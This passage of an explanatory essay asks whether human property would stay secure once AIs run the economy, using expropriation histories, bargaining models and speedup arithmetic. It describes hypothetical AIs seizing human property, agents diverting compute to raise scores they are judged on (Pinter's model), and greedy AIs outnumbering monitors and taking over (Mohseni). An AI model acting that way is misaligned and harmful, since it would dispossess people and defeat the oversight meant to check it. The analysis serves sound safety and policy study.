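0.94 × (1 − F × L)

The record of past shareholders suggests that L is between one-third and 70%. If F is 10%, between 87% and 91% of owners keep their property. If F is 50%, the range is 61% to 78%, and if F is 90%, it is 35% to 66%. History gives a rough value for L but none for F, because no state has ever handed its administration and army to machines.

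### Would AIs fear being next?

Assadi thinks human owners could be safe even after AIs no longer need them. He treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it. His example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they could easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. AIs with property of their own would have the same worry if they robbed humans.

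In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that useful AIs are easy to distinguish from useless owners, so productive AIs could agree to take the property of owners who do no productive work without feeling threatened themselves. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will become obsolete too. When better models replace them, they will still have savings but, like the human owners, will no longer do productive work, so a rule that lets workers take the property of the idle would be bad for them as well.

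Filan found it plausible that AIs would keep overtaking one another, but asked what would happen if a top group never became obsolete and did 60% of the work, while weaker AIs did 40%. Assadi suggested that if the top group robbed the humans, the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay. Filan replied that the top group could also seize the weaker AIs' computers and run copies of itself on them, which makes conquest more tempting than it is for people. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs about to lose theirs could destroy them first, but the two did not settle the question.

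Filan also asked why people don't already behave as Assadi's theory predicts. Most people who expect powerful AI still eat meat, although they could set an example by sparing weaker creatures. Assadi answered that animals don't follow such a rule, and that few people have yet thought about the example they are setting.

Past seizures give each side some support. As evidence that expropriation ruins an economy, Assadi cites Russia's War Communism of 1918 to 1921, when industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from working peasants and manufacturers, so this case doesn't test Filan's objection. Japan's land reform is a better test, because it treated absentee landlords more harshly than resident ones. The tenants who received the land had little reason to fear that it would be taken from them next.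 The Tudors took all the monasteries' land, and the gentry eagerly bought it.

The princes are better evidence for Assadi's view. Germany's princes had the same constitutional protection as every farmer, and in the 1920s they kept much of their property. India's princes later lost their pensions, which were protected by a clause written only for them. These cases suggest that human owners would be safer under the same property law as AIs than under a special guarantee for humans, which AIs could abolish without weakening their own rights.

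Assadi makes a similar point about Tasmania, where the settlers and the islanders had never shared a legal system. He contrasts them with Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may not understand how Amazon works, but both are subject to the same law, and Amazon does not rob him.

Assadi names three developments that could defeat his argument. A single AI might outgrow everyone else and no longer need to reassure anyone. AIs might become so good at cooperating that they no longer needed property rights, or they might agree to respect property only among themselves. He puts the chance of a runaway burst of software self-improvement, which could produce the single dominant AI, at 5% to 10%. In the interview he also put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures are guesses about outcomes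 worse than losing an estate.

### What humans could offer or threaten

A different case for AI property rights assumes that humans still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that if AIs could make contracts, humans and AIs would both gain from billions of small trades and lose by fighting. A single promise of peace would not work, because if the AIs broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could stay valuable for longer than many expect. Even if AIs are better at every task, they may gain by leaving some tasks to people and spending their own time on more valuable ones. But a rentier who only collects dividends sells no labor, so this reason for peace gets weaker as people stop working.

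Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when AIs that care nothing for humans would still leave them as well off as before. Let x be the share of all resources that humans need for this, θ the fraction of their output that AIs could produce without human help, and γ the damage humans could do if talks failed, as a fraction of the AIs' full output. The AIs will agree to leave humans that much only if

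x < (1 − θ) + γ

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands 20 times as productive, so that people need only 5% of them to live as they did before. If AIs would lose 10% of their output without human help, they still come out ahead by leaving humans 5%. If they would lose only 2%, they will leave humans 5% only if humans could also do damage worth more than 3% of output. Under the model's assumptions, the damage people can do will shrink relative to what AIs produce. Once people can neither help nor harm AIs, an AI that does not care about them loses by leaving them anything, however rich the economy is.

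This assumes that the AIs want what humans own. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that a self-sufficient AI with no interest in human resources would have little reason to steal them. An acquisitive AI that still needed human output would leave people enough to stay productive, but a sensible slave owner would do the same for slaves. Mohseni agrees that an AI that can get what it wants elsewhere may leave humans alone, but adds that AIs could make people poorer just by outbidding them for land and energy. Owners would then keep legal title to their capital, but their income would buy less, as happened to holders of British consols.

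### Support for people who do not work

Rich countries already support many people whose labor has little market value, including the elderly, disabled and destitute. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) take this as evidence that such support could continue after AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI and robots that can do nearly all human work). They describe the support as a game among the rich, in which each taxpayer helps fund a legal system that makes the others pay, and would face punishment for refusing to contribute.

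Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem, because retired people vote and most taxpayers expect to grow old. Support for people with severe lifelong disabilities is a closer parallel, since most taxpayers know they will never need it. But these people have relatives who work and vote, whereas AIs would have no such ties to humans unless training created something similar. Trammell and Ho themselves call the arrangement fragile if it depends only on goodwill among the wealthy.

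They therefore rank the proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control each gives ordinary people over the capital:

| Proposal | What people control |
|---|---|
| Gifts from the owners of the machines | Nothing |
| A universal basic income | Their votes for the government that taxes the owners |
| A state investment fund | The same votes, while the state also acts as a shareholder |
| Shares for every citizen | Their own shares and shareholder votes |
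| Shares with kill switches | The power to shut down or destroy particular machines |

Everyone above the last row would be a passive owner or a dependent, whose claim has value only if others honor it. Kill switches would give people some force of their own, which is γ in Mohseni's model. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that it could be extremely dangerous if done badly. Trammell and Patel make the same general point, that people no longer needed for production may still have power if they can destroy it. The generous bonds given to Kagoshima's armed samurai suggest that such a threat can be worth something, though it didn't save the rebels among them a year later.

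### Half a percent per generation

An annual risk of expropriation that has been low may rise if far more happens in each year. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this problem in a 2016 exchange with Robin Hanson on the website Econlib. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of "ems", software copies of human brains that run much faster than the originals. Hanson had called it reasonable to hope that ordinary humans would become this world's retirees, since ems might share laws, banks and friendships with them. Caplan replied that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be around 40%.

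The sum is right if a human year contains about 100 generations of ems:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%

At 25 years per generation, that is 2,500 years of em history. If ems lived through only 1,000 years, or 40 generations, the chance would be 18%.

The 0.5% is assumed rather than estimated, but it is low by historical standards. Spread over 25 years, it is 0.02% a year, a tenth of the highest rate that fits the record of shareholders whose protectors survived (0.2%). At that higher rate, owners would have less than a 1% chance of keeping their property for 2,500 years.

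Hanson replied that Caplan thought he was offering more reassurance than he was. He said he had pointed to a hope, could give few guarantees, and could say little about what would follow the age of em, which might last a year or two. He did not dispute the arithmetic in this reply, and Caplan asked again whether his own argument was wrong.

The weak point in Caplan's calculation is the assumption that each generation poses an independent risk. Suppose the 0.5% instead reflects our ignorance of what ems would be like. Then there is a 0.5% chance that ems are disposed to rob humans, and if every generation has the same character, the risk is still 0.5% after 100 generations. Later generations would resemble earlier ones without being identical, so the true risk is probably between 0.5% and the 39% that independence implies.

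Filan raised a similar worry about the number of AIs, since one theft of human property could make others more likely. If each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of starting to take human property, 139 AIs are enough to make a first theft more likely than not. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

### Thirty years at ten times the speed

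A smaller speedup also makes a large difference. Suppose AI makes political and economic change ten times as fast, so that 30 calendar years contain as many chances of losing property as 300 years did in the past. If the past annual loss rate was h, the share of owners left after 30 years falls from (1 − h)³⁰ to (1 − h)³⁰⁰.

| Historical annual loss rate | Left after 30 years at normal speed | Left after 30 years at tenfold speed |
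|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, while the protector stands | 94% | 55% |
| 0.7%, within the combined estimate | 81% | 12% |
| 2.5%, as for the German dynasties | 47% | 0.05% |

At least some of the risk probably depends on how many disruptive events occur rather than how many years pass. Owners mostly lost their property because of events such as wars, revolutions or changes in how rulers raised money. If AI makes such events more frequent, the risk per year rises. A new generation of AI models might be one such event, since the new models could reconsider arrangements that earlier models accepted.

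But not everything would speed up. Elections and court cases would still take months or years as long as humans ran them, and factories and power stations take time to build. Suppose half of a 0.7% annual risk comes from events that stay at human speed and the other half from events that become ten times as frequent. After 30 years, 31% of owners would still have their property, compared with 12% if all of the events became ten times as frequent.

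The speed also matters less if most of the danger comes right after a change of power. The estimates for shareholders assume the losses came within about ten years of the protector's fall. At tenfold speed, this dangerous period would last one year, but the same share of owners would lose their property. If the survivors then faced a risk of 0.2% per historical year, between 17% and 37% of the original owners would still have their property after 30 calendar years, compared with 29% to 64% at normal speed. However, owners would have only one year to find a new protector.

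### Keeping the property but losing the share

None of these calculations covers dilution, which in Millidge's account ended the landed aristocracy's dominance during the Industrial Revolution. AI could dilute today's owners in the same way, even if nobody took anything from them.

Spreading money across the whole stock market may not be enough protection, because much of the new wealth may never reach the market. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that can buy shares of listed AI companies but not founders' stakes or shares in firms that have yet to go public. These households cannot fully insure themselves against a sudden leap in AI that shifts income toward the holders of private stakes. After such a leap, they still own every share they bought, but they receive a smaller part of total income.

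Very fast growth could make this loss of share easy to bear. Suppose humans own everything at the start. The table shows what share they would need 30 years later to be as rich as before.

| Economy's yearly growth | Size after 30 years | Human share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.4 times | 41% |
| 10% | 17 times | 5.7% |
| 30% | 2,620 times | 0.04% |

Fast growth would also make a partial seizure less serious. An owner left with 3%, like the Japanese landlords who received their money in 1949, would be back to the original sum after about 13 years in an economy growing by 30% a year. This is the best reason to think that past loss rates are too pessimistic a guide, since no expropriated owner could invest in an economy growing that fast. Growth would not help an owner who lost everything, and it would help less than the table suggests if land and energy became scarce, because people need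 both and AIs could outbid them.

The figures are also averages for all of humanity. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many others have most of their savings in a house, which Trammell and Patel think would gain little from automation. Secure title would protect these people's possessions, but it would not give them an income to live on.

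### Conditions without a precedent

Some critics think loss rates are irrelevant because existing titles might not be honored after such a change. They see property as a database entry that counts only while someone powerful honors it. Even an AI that respected contracts could persuade owners to sign their assets away, and one that cared about everybody might see no reason to preserve today's distribution of wealth. Those who cite rentier fortunes as evidence of secure ownership reply that companies will probably train AIs to obey the law, and that the people who oversee the change will be rich enough to want to keep the existing order.

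*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also accepts that a sufficiently capable AI could ignore human property rights, capture all physical capital and set people's incomes, possibly at zero. It assumes this does not happen, since no tax or benefit policy would matter if it did. That assumption is reasonable in a policy study, but a forecast of whether ownership is secure has to include the possibility of such a seizure. The closest precedent among the stock markets is Russia in 1917, which would put L near 100%.

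Past owners could also protect themselves by holding property in several countries, as the family of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha did. AI could make capital easier to move in some ways. Trammell and Patel calculate that if investors send all their new money to the lower-taxed of two countries, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade when returns are 5% a year, and after only one year when they are 100%. But moving capital to another country does not protect its owners if the same few AI systems run the courts, police and payments in both.

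Suppose an investor divides a fortune equally among 20 countries, and each country has a 19% chance of taking its part within 30 years, equivalent to an annual rate of 0.7%. The chance of losing more than half the fortune is about 1 in 2,800 if the countries act independently, but 19% if one system protects the property in all 20.

AI agents could also cause a loss that hits every owner at once without changing who owns what. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks that raise a score the owners don't care about, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. As agents divert more, the remaining useful work becomes more profitable, which discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. That loss would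 reduce the firms' profits but not the agents' scores, so the risk of it makes useful work less attractive to the agents.

If a common loss would destroy half of output, for example, owners can expect to keep 97.5% of profits when the probability of that loss is 5%, but only 80% when it is 40%. The economy can therefore settle into a state with little diversion or one with a lot. Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, asked leading AI models for plausible values and found that their central estimates allowed only the state with little diversion, "for now". The exercise was exploratory, and some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios led to much larger losses.

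Finally, there is no precedent for a police force and army without people in them. Past rulers needed soldiers and officials who expected pay and sometimes disobeyed, as the unpaid Spanish troops did in Flanders. Mohseni argues that if laws still protect humans who have lost all bargaining power, that protection depends entirely on whoever enforces the laws. The enforcer would be another AI or a constraint built into the AIs, so property law could not replace making AIs care about people.

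Mohseni also models AIs that monitor one another. Some leave humans a share x of resources, and others leave them nothing and so have more with which to multiply. Let q be the chance that honest monitors catch an AI of the greedy kind, and σ the fraction of its resources that it then loses. If the monitors come from the same population, greedy AIs die out only while their share of it is below

1 − x / (σ × q)

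Suppose humans get 10% of resources, monitors catch 40% of offenders, and an offender loses half of what it has. The tipping point is then 50%. If more than half of the AIs are greedy, too few honest monitors remain to stop them from taking over. If humans got 15%, the tipping point would fall to 25%, because AIs would gain more by taking the human share.
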